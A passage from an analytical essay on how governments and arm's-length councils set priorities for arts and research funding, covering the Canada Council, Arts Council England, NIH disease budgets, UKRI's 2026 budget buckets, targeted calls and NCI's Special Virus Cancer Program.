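Some of the arts were also in better shape in 1957 than "barren" suggests. The Council found nine orchestras to support in its first year. The Royal Winnipeg Ballet was nearly 20 years old. *Canadian Art*, one of the first magazines to get a grant, had a circulation of 6,000 and was already covering its costs. It applied for the grant to improve its text and reproductions.

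Ticket sales and other earned income in the performing arts rose from $2.4 million in 1957 to $9 million in 1967–68. Most of that growth came before Parliament's large increase in the Council's budget, so audiences were apparently growing while grants were still small. The early grants may have helped by paying for tours that reached new audiences, but they are unlikely to explain all of the growth.

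Several other policies had similar effects. From 1971, Canada's broadcasting regulator required 30 percent of the music on AM radio to be Canadian, which gave Canadian musicians an audience whether or not they had ever won a grant. The Council's contribution is probably easiest to defend in dance, opera and orchestral music, which are expensive to perform and gained little or nothing from the quota.

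The causes are harder to separate for books. The Council's block grants subsidized publishing, and publishers could also get help from other parts of government. University expansion mattered too. In 1957 Claxton expected the number of undergraduates to double by 1965. More graduates meant more people likely to buy serious novels and more lecturers who might assign them. The Council had helped pay for university buildings, so this growth was not wholly separate from its work.

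The Massey Commission had proposed many of these measures together, and the government acted on several within a couple of decades. This was sensible policy, but it makes the effect of any one measure very hard to isolate.

Famous grant recipients don't settle the matter either. The Council supported Margaret Atwood and Michael Ondaatje in 1968–69, but they are easy to pick out in hindsight. In Britain, the chairman of the Scottish Arts Council approved £8,000 in 1996 for J.K. Rowling, then unknown, because the head of his literature department thought her book was brilliant. He recalled in Prospect's *Hands off the arts* (2006) that Rowling later told him the money had transformed her life. It was an excellent choice, made on expert judgement with no priority for children's fantasy. But she had already written the first Harry Potter book, so the grant can't be the reason it exists.

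A fair test would compare artists who narrowly won grants with artists who narrowly missed them. In 1990–91 the Council received 4,559 applications for individual arts awards and turned down 3,523, so both groups were large. Researchers could follow them for 20 years and record the works they finished, the audiences they reached, and how many were still working as artists in Canada. They would also have to track other support, because a novelist refused by the Council might have won a provincial grant.

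Even this comparison would measure only the effect of individual grants. A theatre that the Council supported could still produce a refused playwright's play, so the comparison would understate the effect of the whole system. To estimate that effect, researchers would need places or art forms that got support at different times for reasons unrelated to their promise. The Council gave dance its own section in 1967–68 and media arts one in 1983–84, but it probably did so because those forms were already growing.

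The Council therefore probably helped Canada to have more professional art than it would otherwise have had, particularly in the expensive performing arts, though these figures don't show how much more.

### Keynes and the choice between standards and access

Britain's council grew out of a wartime scheme. In 1940 a charity, the Pilgrim Trust, gave £25,000 to keep music and art going during the blackout, and the Treasury soon offered £50,000 if others would match it. By 1945–46 the state was paying the full cost, £235,000 a year, and the government made the scheme permanent as the Arts Council of Great Britain.

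Its chairman was the economist John Maynard Keynes. In a 1945 broadcast, which the Royal Commission on National Development in the Arts, Letters and Sciences quoted at length, he described a semi-independent body that would help serious groups formed on private or local initiative. Keynes said of the artist, "He cannot be told his direction; he does not know it himself." Polanyi later made a similar argument about scientists.

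But the Arts Council's founding charter included two goals that can conflict, and Keynes's principle doesn't settle how to choose between them. The council was to improve the standard of the arts and to make them more accessible to people throughout the country. With a little spare money, it could pay for better singers at a London opera house or send a modest company around towns that had no opera. A panel of musicians can judge which performance would be better, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether one superb evening in London is worth more to the nation than twenty decent ones elsewhere.

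The Arts Council spent most of its early money on raising artistic standards. Claxton said in 1957 that it received £900,000 a year and spent two-thirds of it on the Covent Garden opera and the Royal Ballet. Critics of a broad purpose would predict this concentration of money in one city and a few established companies. The Canada Council spread its money more widely, but still unevenly. It reported that the city of Toronto received 23 percent of its funding in 1999–2000, when about 8 percent of Canadians lived there. The report also found that the National Ballet received more than half of the city's dance money.

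### The 2022 instruction and the Hodge review

By the 2010s ministers wanted evidence that Arts Council England, which had taken over the old council's work in England, was serving their aims. A government review said the organisation should show how it invested public money in line with government priorities, according to *Policy Perspective*, a commentary on the review.

In 2022 Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, went further and ordered Arts Council England to move money out of London (Newcastle University, 2022). The aim was "levelling up", a Conservative election promise to spread economic opportunity around the country. The Royal Opera House, the National Theatre and the Southbank Centre lost funding. English National Opera lost its entire annual grant and was offered money to help it leave London.

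London's mayor estimated the cuts at more than £50 million, while Prospect's *The Arts Council is harming the cultural organisations it should help* estimated the diverted money at around £30 million. The article opposes the change but accepts that the Council made progress in the regions and funded a more diverse set of organisations.

Elected politicians had a good claim to decide this question, since it concerned where the benefits should fall. The instruction also moved money quickly, after London had kept a very large share for decades under a founding purpose that mentioned access. Its weakness was that the losses were obvious and immediate, while the gains depended on audiences and companies that would take years to build. The amount of money moved doesn't show whether the instruction worked, because that depends on who attends what in the towns that gained.

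Critics have since attacked the Council for different reasons. The Spectator Australia's *The growing revolt against Arts Council England* (2023) quotes the arts commentator Richard Morrison, who thought the Council seemed determined to shift subsidy towards amateurs and community projects. An opinion piece, Nation.Cymru's *The Arts Council and the erosion of artistic freedom and excellence* (2026), claims that governments have completely captured Britain's arts councils. Morrison's complaint is that access has taken precedence over standards. The second complaint is that governments made that choice, and even someone who welcomed the move out of London could share it.

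Margaret Hodge, a Labour peer, then led an independent review of Arts Council England. The Council accepted every recommendation, as the chair of the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee noted when asking the Council's leaders how hard the changes would be to deliver. The Council may have agreed with all of them, but it also depends on ministers for its money, which gives it strong reasons to accept a review that the government has endorsed. A government can therefore use such a review to steer a council without issuing an order.

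### Whether councils yield without being told to

A 2017 study based on a doctoral dissertation argued that Canadian arts councils often yield to government priorities in this way despite their formal independence, and that juries don't always decide on artistic merit alone. It explains this through "symbolic power", the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for influence that works because people accept it as legitimate. For example, a council might adopt a minister's language about diversity or exports because respectable institutions now talk that way.

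The study examined tensions between councils, jurors and government agencies. Its evidence included the confidential "jury charge", the instructions that the Canada Council and the Ontario Arts Council give juries before they deliberate. This evidence is useful because such instructions can change a decision without appearing in any law or budget.

However, when a council's instructions match government policy, it is hard to tell whether the council yielded. It may have held the same view first, or both may have responded to the same public debate. Madden (2009), who reviewed arts funding around the world in *The Independence of Government Arts Funding*, argues that a council's independence depends partly on informal customs and individual personalities, which outsiders can rarely observe. The 2017 study may well have identified real instances of yielding, but this kind of evidence can't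 establish how often it happens.

Brault's account of the Canada Council fits both readings. The Council announced its new programmes before the 2015 election, and he says the design was its own. After the government promised to admit 28,000 Syrian refugees, the Council quickly set up a fund with an insurance company to give them free cultural events. It also created a programme for the 150th anniversary of Canadian Confederation within weeks. Brault believes that a publicly funded council has a duty to contribute to wider goals such as exports, jobs and community building, so the Council under him didn't need a directive to pursue them.

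Elections would offer a better test of whether councils yield to governments. If they do, their priorities should move towards those of each new government, even when its views are opposite to those of the last. A council whose priorities stay the same after a change of government is more likely to be following its own judgement.

### Priorities hidden in juries and eligibility rules

An arts council that names no priorities still has to decide who can apply and who will judge the applications, and both decisions favour some art over other art.

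The Canada Council's *Glossary of Council Terms* says that the Council gives grants to professional Canadian artists and organisations. Limiting grants to Canadians does much to serve a national culture, because whatever the jury picks will add to the work of Canadian artists. Jurors don't need to ask whether a poem is patriotic or set in Canada. The rule is easy to apply and leaves artists free to choose their content, which is probably why it has caused less trouble than attempts to judge content.

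"Professional" is a less obvious choice. It excludes amateur choirs and village theatre, even though the Council's purpose includes the enjoyment of the arts and many people enjoy them by taking part. The Council seems to have recognised the problem. Its programme for Indigenous art gives some small grants to aspiring and non-professional artists, which most of its other programmes don't.

A funder's programme categories also affect what it supports. When each art form had its own programmes, an artist whose work fell between art forms had nowhere obvious to apply. Brault says the old structure restricted the Council's response to new kinds of art. It may have made experimental work a low priority, even though nobody had declared it one.

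The choice of jurors can work the same way. The Canada Council's *1976-77 Annual Report* says proudly that its lists of panels and juries "read like a Who's Who". Eminent jurors know their fields well, but most became eminent by succeeding at kinds of art that people already admired. A critic in Rungh's *Art Funding After Art Juries* argues that ideas about quality can act as barriers to access, and that visual art juries keep their reasons secret, so a rejected artist can't tell what standard the jury used.

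Councils now choose jurors much more deliberately. The Toronto Arts Council's *Representation and Peer Assessment* explains that its panels should balance artistic practices, generations and communities. The Ontario Arts Council publishes a list of six priority groups, including Francophone artists and artists outside Toronto. Readers can see what the council wants and object to it, which is harder when a council shows the same preference only in how it selects a jury.

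Staff have considerable influence over this selection. The Canada Council's *Peer Assessment Process Research* (2024) reports that the Council uses about 700 assessors a year and that its programme officers put significant effort into recruiting them. Scores are the main guide to which applications a panel discusses, but officers sometimes add direction from their own knowledge. In 2023 the Council also moved several programmes to panels that mix art forms. A choreographer's proposal that once went to five dancers might now go to one dancer, two musicians, a novelist and a painter. This change probably favours work that appeals across art forms over work that only dancers appreciate.

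The consultants who did that research found that some assessors needed help to feel comfortable judging unfamiliar work. Of the assessors who answered the survey, 87 percent were satisfied with the process, but they were rating a process they had taken part in, and fewer than half of those invited replied. The survey didn't test whether different juries would have chosen different art. A council could find out by sending the same applications to two panels with different members, as researchers have done with medical grants.

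### How far the arts resemble research

The arts councils are the best case for giving a funder a broad purpose, partly because funding art is often easier in some ways than funding research.

An arts council can judge each application almost separately, because the novels or other works it funds don't have to combine to solve a shared problem. A research funder with a practical aim may also have to consider which results are missing. A medical funder could support a hundred good studies of unrelated proteins and leave patients with dementia no better off, because a treatment could depend on three particular results that nobody has produced.

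The arts rarely have a deadline either. Canada wanted a stronger national culture, but it would have suffered no serious harm if its literature had flourished in 1985 instead of 1975. The Council could try things, see what emerged and change its programmes 40 years later, but a government facing an epidemic doesn't have time to work this way.

The most important difference between arts and science funding is that artistic quality is itself a large part of the aim. Jurors who pick the best play directly serve the public purpose of having good plays, whereas reviewers who pick the best physics proposal serve the public purpose of better batteries only if good physics happens to lead to them. The humanities fall somewhere in between. A fine history of Quebec is valuable in itself, like a novel, but other historians will rely on it and need it to be correct.

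Even in the arts, expert judgement stopped being enough once governments cared about something besides quality. Jurors could say which opera company was better, but not whether it should be in London, and British ministers eventually decided that themselves. A research funder whose aim is a cure or a safer technology will face questions that judgements of quality can't settle from its first year.

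## Setting priorities by dividing the budget

A government that wants more cancer research but can't judge the proposals can set the budget for it and let experts choose the projects. This is the most common compromise between political control and peer review.

### Budgeting by disease at NIH

NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres. Many specialise in a disease, such as the National Cancer Institute, while others cover an organ, a stage of life or a field of science. Each has its own budget and generally funds the best-scored applications in its area until the money runs out, so a larger budget lets it fund applications further down the ranking.

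Suppose two institutes each receive 500 applications of similar quality, and one can afford 100 grants while the other can afford 50. A proposal at the 15th percentile would win a grant at the first institute but not at the second. By setting the two budgets, Congress has decided the outcome for proposals between the 10th and 20th percentiles, although no politician has read them.

NIH's director negotiates a budget request with the health department and the White House, and Congress then revises it. Hegde (2009), in *Political Influence behind the Veil of Peer Review*, examined these revisions from 1984 to 2003. In 16 of those 20 years, the subcommittees responsible for NIH changed the split between institutes. For 1994, the House added $269 million to the president's request, and every institute except the centre for human genome research got at least what it had asked for.

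Congress also steers money within institutes through the reports that accompany its spending bills. One House report for 1984 followed testimony from parents of children with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that blisters the skin. It directed the relevant institute to expand research on the disease and to explain before the next year's hearings how it had done so. Another, for 1996, urged NIH's alcohol institute to support studies of moderate wine drinking. These reports don't have the force of law, but agencies take them seriously because the same members will vote on their next budget.

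Members almost never named a university that should get the money. Hegde found no such instructions in the House subcommittee's reports and two in the Senate subcommittee's. One directed $4.5 million towards a cancer centre at West Virginia University when Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia was that subcommittee's second most senior member.

### Whether politicians steer the money home

Hegde suspected that members could help universities in their states without naming them, by supporting fields in which those universities stood to gain. He tested this on NIH grants to 8,310 institutions, comparing each institution's funding in years when its state had members on the House subcommittee with other years. Each additional member was associated with 5.9 percent more NIH funding. The figure was 8.8 percent for state universities and 10.3 percent for small firms. He attributed $1.7 billion, or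 a little under 5 percent, of the $37 billion that NIH awarded in 2002 and 2003 to the influence of committee members.

The extra money went to fields in which the represented institutions were relatively weak. Bush had feared this kind of political interference, though Kilgore might have liked that it spread the money around.

One of Hegde's checks supports the idea that having a member raised an institution's funding. Institutions got about 6 percent more while their state had a member, and their funding returned to its old level after the member left. Most departures were through death or retirement, so falling grants are unlikely to have caused them. But other checks gave weaker support. Hegde found no clear effect for institutions in a member's own district. When he separated states with one member from states with two, a single member appeared to make no difference, although the estimate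 was imprecise.

Hannum (2016), in *A Replication of "Political Influence behind the Veil of Peer Review"*, then re-examined the data and concluded that they did not support Hegde's main finding, so it would be unwise to rely on the 5.9 percent figure. This casts doubt on whether members' home states profit, but the subcommittee reports are still good evidence that Congress steers money between diseases. Even if Hegde was right, about 95 percent of the money went where it would have gone anyway, and that much influence seems tolerable if it keeps politicians away from individual grants.

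### When research helps with a different disease

Dividing a budget by disease assumes that money for a disease mostly produces results for that disease. The other Senate instruction that Hegde found gives a reason to doubt this. In it, senators directed up to $1 million of the cancer institute's budget to a retrovirus centre and praised the expertise of Iowa State University, in the subcommittee chairman's home state. They noted that retroviral infections in farm animals are good models for both leukaemia and AIDS, so a cancer budget could have ended up paying for AIDS research.

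Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, measured how NIH money affects patenting by companies. NIH may spend more on promising areas where companies would have filed patents anyway, so they used quirks in NIH's review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. In a 2015 version of the paper, they estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents. According to NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting*, a summary of that version, the companies did not cut their research in other areas.

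They also traced links from particular grants to patents, instead of assuming that a cancer grant leads to a cancer patent. This matters because grants seem to influence patents mostly through published papers, which anyone can read, including a company working on another disease. Economists who followed NIH grants over 27 years found that about 10 percent produced a patent directly, while 30 percent produced papers that later patents cited. Favouring applied work would not have helped officials pick out the useful grants, since patents were about as likely to draw on basic research.

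A budget line therefore has much more control over which researchers get funded than over which patients benefit. Someone who judged the cancer institute only by new cancer treatments would miss part of its value, and might not notice that a cut there had slowed research on something else. But spillover also makes mistakes in dividing the budget less harmful, because if Congress gives too much to one disease, some of the benefit will probably reach related diseases.

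But research in one field helps another only if somebody is ready to use the results. Large budgets in related fields may do little for a disease that few researchers study and that no company expects to profit from treating. The case for a separate budget line is probably strongest for such diseases.

### UKRI's four buckets

Britain recently began dividing its main research budget by purpose, into categories that officials call "buckets". UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, published in December 2025, covers £38.6 billion over the four financial years from April 2026.

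| Bucket | Four-year total | Share of the whole budget | Share if shared needs are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | £14.5 billion | 37.6% | 48.0% |
| Government and social priorities | £8.3 billion | 21.5% | 27.5% |
| Support for innovative companies | £7.4 billion | 19.2% | 24.5% |
| Shared needs, such as doctoral training, institutes and infrastructure | £8.4 billion | 21.8% | |

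People quote very different percentages for this budget because they divide by different totals. A UKRI diagram shows curiosity-driven research receiving 50.6 percent in 2026–27, but its total leaves out the fourth bucket. Including that bucket lowers the share to just under 40 percent. Liz Kendall, then science secretary, used the whole £38.6 billion when she said that nearly a fifth would go to national priorities. Either total is defensible, since the fourth bucket supports the other three, but UKRI's 50.6 percent can't be compared directly with Kendall's figure.

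Even specialists can make mistakes with these budget categories. CaSE's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025), an analysis by a group that campaigns for science funding, reports that artificial intelligence will rise from 15 to 32 percent of the government-priorities bucket by 2029–30. But Salmon and Coe's *The great UKRI budget shake-up* puts AI programmes at £400 million a year by then, which would be less than a fifth of that bucket. The 32 percent seems to be AI's share of the money for industrial strategy sectors alone.

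The label "curiosity-driven" also covers more than open calls. About £8.9 billion of the £14.5 billion is quality-related funding, a block grant that English universities can spend on research as they choose. Another £2.3 billion goes to institutes, open-access publishing and other items. That leaves £3.3 billion, under 9 percent of UKRI's budget, for projects on subjects that applicants choose. UKRI expects to spend over £6.3 billion on research grants in total, so nearly half of the grant money will come through programmes tied to government priorities.

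### What changed, and what stayed flat

Under the old model, used for 2025–26, UKRI announced a budget for each research council, and the councils had much more say over which subjects to fund. UKRI now gives figures for individual councils only for applicant-led research. It lists the priority money by industrial sector and will spend much of it through programmes that cross council boundaries, each led by the head of a council. Experts still assess a battery chemist's proposal, but the chemist's council has less say over how much money goes to battery research.

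UKRI warned that the new figures can't be compared directly with earlier budgets, and CaSE complained that this makes it hard to see which areas are gaining. UKRI's diagram still allows a rough comparison for the first year. Applicant-led research rose from £737 million to £815 million, and block grants from £2,227 million to £2,258 million. Innovation spending rose from £906 million to £1,115 million, the largest increase of the three in both cash and percentage terms.

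The curiosity-driven bucket is flat in cash terms, at £3,653 million in 2026–27 and £3,638 million in 2029–30. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, it would buy about 6 percent less in 2029–30. UKRI's total budget grows to almost £10 billion over the same period, so all the growth goes to other spending. This is partly due to reclassification, because UKRI is moving some spending between buckets in 2027–28.

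Patrick Vallance, then science minister, told a House of Lords committee in March 2026 that the numbers all increase. He was referring to applicant-led funding, which will reach £866 million by 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *Anxiety 'understandable' but science money 'is there'*. That funding does rise, but mostly in the first year, and the later increases would only match inflation of 2 percent.

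### Kendall's defence and her critics

In November 2025 Kendall argued that steering money towards national priorities is compatible with the Haldane principle. She said people had mischaracterised the principle since the 1960s as requiring public research to be completely separate from policy goals, as Times Higher Education's *Kendall* (2025) reported. Her legal case is strong, because the statute covers only decisions on individual proposals.

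She also compared research with Britain's Olympic team, which rose to second place in 2016 after officials gave the most money to the best-performing sports. This comparison is less convincing. Olympic officials know in advance which events will be held, and they find out within four years whether they chose well. Funding the strongest sports also differs from funding the greatest needs. Kendall's priorities included cures for diseases and clean energy, and a country can be weak in a subject it badly needs.

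In *Cuts to fundamental research will hurt the UK's leadership in astronomy*, the astrophysicist Chris Lintott (2026) objected that applied science, and companies hiring for clean energy or AI, depend on the basic research that was losing money. CaSE complained that nobody had explained how UKRI arrived at the amount for each sector. That is a serious complaint about a system whose main justification is democratic, because voters can hardly hold ministers to account for priorities if they can't see the reasons for them.

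The argument became much angrier over the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds astronomy, particle physics and nuclear physics and runs large laboratories. In January 2026 its head told researchers that funding for those fields would fall by about 30 percent. Robert Massey of the Royal Astronomical Society told Space.com that Britain might help to build giant telescopes and then lack the money to use their data (*UK government proposes 30% budget cut to astronomy and physics research*).

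UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, blamed rising costs. STFC's core budget was roughly flat, rising from £835 million to £842 million by 2030, but energy prices and exchange rates had added more than £50 million a year to its costs. It had to spend £162 million less than it had forecast. Chapman also wrote that the government had given UKRI clear direction to "do fewer things better", according to Times Higher Education's *More 'tough decisions' on science spending to come*. Rising costs seem to have caused the shortfall, but UKRI's overall budget was growing, so leaving physics to cover so much of it was also a choice about priorities.

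The changeover led three more councils, covering medicine, biology and engineering, to suspend some of their main funding routes, as reported in Times Higher Education's *UKRI chief blames leaks as cuts 'not well communicated'*. This left researchers who relied on open calls with fewer grants to apply for, even though the reform was supposed to protect them.

### Revisions since April 2026

The new budgets took effect in April 2026. By July UKRI had cancelled several significant international projects, and the Institute of Physics called the cuts "ruinous" (Banks, *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*, 2026). UKRI also decided to withdraw funding from the Jodrell Bank radio observatory. In September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to save the observatory's research (Times Higher Education, *Burnham vows to save Jodrell Bank research following outcry*,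 2026).

A prime minister who rescues one observatory comes much closer to breaching the Haldane principle than a minister who sets budget shares. But the October Budget included no rescue for Jodrell Bank, and Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, took this as a sign that ministers were respecting the division between their decisions and UKRI's.

Ministers did change the shares. In October Burnham pledged £1 billion through UKRI over four years for clusters of innovative firms and universities. Salmon (2026) reports in *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?* that the science minister told MPs the money would come from reprioritising within UKRI and "clearly" not from curiosity-driven research. If all of it comes from the priorities and company buckets, the pledge will redirect about 6 percent of their combined total, although some of that money may already have been going to such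 clusters.

The October Budget also cut departments' capital budgets, which include research, by a further 1 percent for three years to help pay for defence. Coe estimates that this cut and an earlier one will leave the science ministry with about £1 billion less to spend. UKRI gets most of that ministry's capital money. The government was therefore revising the four-year settlement within seven months of its taking effect. It's too early to say whether the buckets have improved research, because projects funded under them have barely begun.

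### What a budget share can't do

Multi-year grants make budget shares slow to change. For example, a funder might spend £100 million a year on four-year grants, a quarter of which end each year, and want to raise its spending on batteries from £10 million to £30 million. Grants ending in other subjects free up £22.5 million a year. Making the whole shift in one year would take £20 million of that and cut new grants in those subjects by 89 percent. Spreading the shift over four years would reduce the cut to about 22 percent. A growing budget makes this easier, which is one reason the threat to UKRI's settlement matters.

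Giving a subject its own share of the budget also creates a group that will defend that share. Once a disease has its own institute, its patients and researchers will notice a cut much sooner than anyone notices what the money achieved elsewhere. The Jodrell Bank campaign, for example, reached the prime minister within weeks. Such groups can help a neglected subject, but they also make its share hard to shrink after the need has passed.

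Researchers may also change how they describe their projects more than they change the research itself. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) classified more than 26,000 health projects funded by the European Union and NIH since 2008. The EU sets new priorities for its collaborative programmes every seven years, and its projects shifted markedly towards diagnosis, public health and health systems. NIH's projects, mostly proposed by researchers, changed less. But the papers from the EU projects shifted less than the project descriptions, and basic biology remained central to the papers. Some applicants probably tailored their descriptions to the funder's priorities, though the gap may also arise because projects on health systems produce fewer journal papers than projects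 on cells.

Finally, a larger share of the budget can only fund the proposals that researchers submit. In a field with 500 applications and money for 50, doubling the budget moves the funding line from the 10th percentile to the 20th. The NIH evidence on reviewers' scores suggests that the extra grants would be only modestly worse on average. In a field with 60 applications and money for 30, doubling the budget would fund every application, including those that reviewers thought weak. The money may attract better applicants in later years, but they have to leave other work, and some will need training first. Neglected subjects are often like the second field, so a government that has just made one a priority will probably find its first large budget hard to spend well.

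## Targeted calls and commissioned programmes

A funder that receives too few good proposals on a subject can ask for them with a targeted call, which still leaves researchers to design the projects. It can also commission the work by writing the specification itself and paying someone to carry it out.

### How the two tools work

NIH's usual targeted call is the Request for Applications, a one-time competition for research on a particular disease, population or method. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) puts the typical sum at $2 million to $3 million per call. Subjects have included treatments for opioid abuse and brain tumours in children.

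If NIH staff think too few people study brain tumours in children, they should first find out why. If laboratories lack tumour samples, a call for new drug ideas may attract weak proposals, and a call for a tissue bank would help more. Staff then publish an announcement that describes the gap, the money available and the deadline, and scientists decide what to propose. Applicants compete only with others who answer the same call, so a brain tumour project doesn't have to beat the best work on breast cancer. Britain's Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research, also invites proposals within named subjects.

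Staff first screen out proposals that don't fit the call. Experts then judge quality, and an advisory council considers relevance. In *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, Ginexi traces this division between experts and council to a 1944 law. NIH's first grants staff found their experts in a directory, *American Men of Science*.

Commissioning leaves researchers much less choice. In March 1974 the National Cancer Institute (NCI) advertised for a laboratory to expose rats to smoke from five types of cigarette over a long period. NCI would supply the cigarettes, according to a notice printed alongside The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974). A bidder could offer a better smoking chamber or a lower price, but couldn't propose studying a different substance.

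| | Open call | Targeted call | Commissioned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | Applicant | Funder | Funder |
| Who designs the project | Applicant | Applicant | Mostly the funder |
| What a proposal competes with | Work on many subjects | Work on the same subject | Other bids for the same job |
| How closely the funder follows the work | Periodic reports | Periodic reports | Frequent reviews, with power to change the work |

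NIH has recently almost stopped publishing funding announcements. It used to publish between 650 and 850 a year. In *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years*, a former official writing as formernih (2026) counts 756 in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 in 2026 up to 15 March. Some of these were broad invitations, so the figures don't measure targeted calls exactly, but little-studied diseases have clearly lost one of their main ways of attracting more researchers.

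### What it costs to move a scientist

A targeted call achieves little if the winners would have done the same research anyway. Myers tested for this using 453 NIH calls from 2006 to 2009. He compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because the NIH institutes they applied to had different budgets. Simply comparing winners with losers would have been misleading, because better scientists win more often.

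Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, reports that winners of targeted NIH calls published more than equally good applicants who lost, and that the winners' papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. NIH got extra work on the subject for a few years, but most winners didn't become long-term specialists in it.

Myers then estimated how much money it takes to make a scientist change subject. He measured how far each scientist would have to move by comparing their earlier publications with the objectives of each call. He combined these distances with the money on offer and each scientist's decision whether to apply, and allowed for competition between applicants. If scientists from distant subjects apply only when a call offers a lot of money, their decisions show roughly how much they need to make the move.

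Scientists would change 30 percent of their research only if they expected to receive roughly $4 million, which is far more than NIH awards through any of its common grants.

Suppose an immunologist would have to make a 30 percent change to answer a $2.5 million call. Even if she were certain to win all the money, it would be $1.5 million short of Myers's figure of $4 million. With a one-in-five chance of winning it all, her expected gain is $500,000, an eighth of that figure. At those odds the call would have to offer $20 million, but a sum that large would attract more rivals and lower her chances, and NIH usually splits the money between several winners. A colleague who already works on the subject needs no such inducement, so he will probably apply and she won't.

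Scientists do still change direction, and Myers found that changes of 30 percent were common. Presumably they move because of a surprising result, a new instrument or a good student, and are much harder to move with money towards a subject somebody else has picked.

An earlier version of the paper measured the change differently. Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). This implies initial funding of about $330,000 a year.

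Targeted calls can be worthwhile despite their high costs. In 2018 Myers thought the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar. By 2020 he viewed targeted grants more favourably because the scientists who pursued them seemed to be more productive, which might more than outweigh the extra cost. But productive scientists may still work on the wrong problem, and we can't tell from Myers's estimates whether patients benefited.

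Myers knows of no grant meant only to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always expect papers in return. A funder that wanted newcomers could pay for a year of learning and pilot experiments before it asked for results. It could also train students, who have no established research to give up, though this would take longer.

### The Special Virus Cancer Program

The Special Virus Cancer Program was NCI's attempt to find out whether viruses cause human cancers and, if so, to prevent those cancers with vaccines. The idea came from research on animals. In 1953 researchers confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that a virus could cause leukaemia in mice, and over the next few years found several more cancer viruses, including one that produced 23 types of tumour in hamsters. In 1958 Congress added $1 million to NCI's budget of $27.8 million for this work, as the former NCI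 official Carl Baker recounts in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*.

NCI first spent the money on grants, but its staff soon wanted more control. Laboratories were using mislabelled or contaminated cells, so one group's mistake could mislead another. In the early 1960s staff began planning the research centrally, with a method they called the Convergence Technique. They set goals, listed the scientific problems and worked out what materials researchers would need. Contracts became the main way to carry out the plan.

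The programme's weakest point was its contract review, which was done by NCI staff and invited scientists. In 1973 NCI's advisory board asked a committee under Norton Zinder to review the programme after growing complaints from other scientists. The committee found that most of the people reviewing contracts also held generous contracts, and that until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. It blamed almost automatic renewal for some of the poor research. Good scientists outside the programme sometimes couldn't get the materials it produced.

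The contracts were also large. In one year the programme spent $42 million on 131 of them, about $320,000 each, while NCI's other virology grants averaged about $70,000. The Cancer Letter reported that the Zinder committee objected to giving so few people control of so much of the field's money. The committee did not object to the total sum or to the target, and it thought viruses probably did cause some human cancers.

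NCI replied that 14 reviewers voted on each proposal by secret ballot, and that the contracts had led to 1,183 publications in a year. It also claimed that it was legally obliged to use contracts, because Congress had given it a goal and grants were for research of the investigator's own choice (Cancer History Project, 1974). The secret ballot only partly answers the criticism, because reviewers who held contracts could still vote for each other's proposals. The publication count doesn't show whether the contractors were any closer to a vaccine.

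Frank Rauscher, director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), said that following up a new lead took longer through a contract (12 to 14 months) than through a grant (nine months), according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Needs To Move Quicker On Funding Hot New Leads, Rauscher Says*.

The programme didn't produce the human cancer vaccine it sought, but some of its negative results were useful. One team surveyed cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, a common group of viruses, and found none. Because NCI had funded the team for that purpose, it had to change direction quickly and moved to retroviruses, as a colleague recalls in *Steve Oroszlan*. Retroviruses later became much more important than anyone had planned for, because HIV is a retrovirus.

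Baker argues that the programme helped lay the foundations of molecular biology and gave AIDS researchers many of their tools and ideas. He quotes James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who in 1982 called it an unfair misconception that the programme had failed. Baker was defending work he had helped administer, and he can't show what the same scientists would have done with ordinary grants.

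The best evidence for his view comes from the programme's critics. Zinder's committee wanted NCI to go on supplying standard viruses, cells and animals to researchers. It also said that much of the screening and development work was absolutely necessary but could never have won money from NIH's usual review committees. Reviewers in an open call would probably have neglected this work, because those looking for discoveries have little reason to reward a reliable supply of clean cells.

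The board adopted Zinder's recommendations as policy, including phasing out all existing contracts over three years and letting outsiders compete for the money. NCI also set up a new review committee and required scientists from outside NIH to form a majority of the quorum at each meeting. The closed contract system lost its official backing because other scientists distrusted it, but the search for cancer viruses continued. The Cancer Letter later reported that most board members had come to accept the programme's value, with only one dissenter.

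### Research Applied to National Needs

Until 1968, the law allowed NSF to support only basic research. Its experiment began with an offer of more money. According to the historian Janet Abbate's *Applied Science as a Political Construct* (2025), George Shultz, head of the White House budget office, told NSF's director in December 1970 that President Nixon would seek a large budget increase for NSF if it spent the money on science relevant to national needs. Green and Lepkowski's *A Forgotten Model for Purposeful Science* (2006) describes a blunter offer, with Shultz telling NSF's board that the agency would get no increase without the new programme.

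NSF started Research Applied to National Needs (RANN) in March 1971. It built the programme around work it already supported on earthquakes, weather modification and social problems (National Science Foundation, *Research Applied to National Needs*, 1971). Over six years RANN spent almost half a billion dollars.

To find subjects, NSF relied heavily on a committee of engineers, who asked their academy's members for ideas and received about 700. Panels of 40 people, 35 of them from industry and universities, sorted the ideas, and the committee gave the environment the highest priority. RANN's own tests for a new subject included how important the problem was, what science could do about it and whether anyone was able to do the research, similar to those Weinberg had proposed for choosing between fields. GAO's *Opportunities For Improved Management Of The Research Applied To National Needs*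 (1975), an audit for Congress, describes this process.

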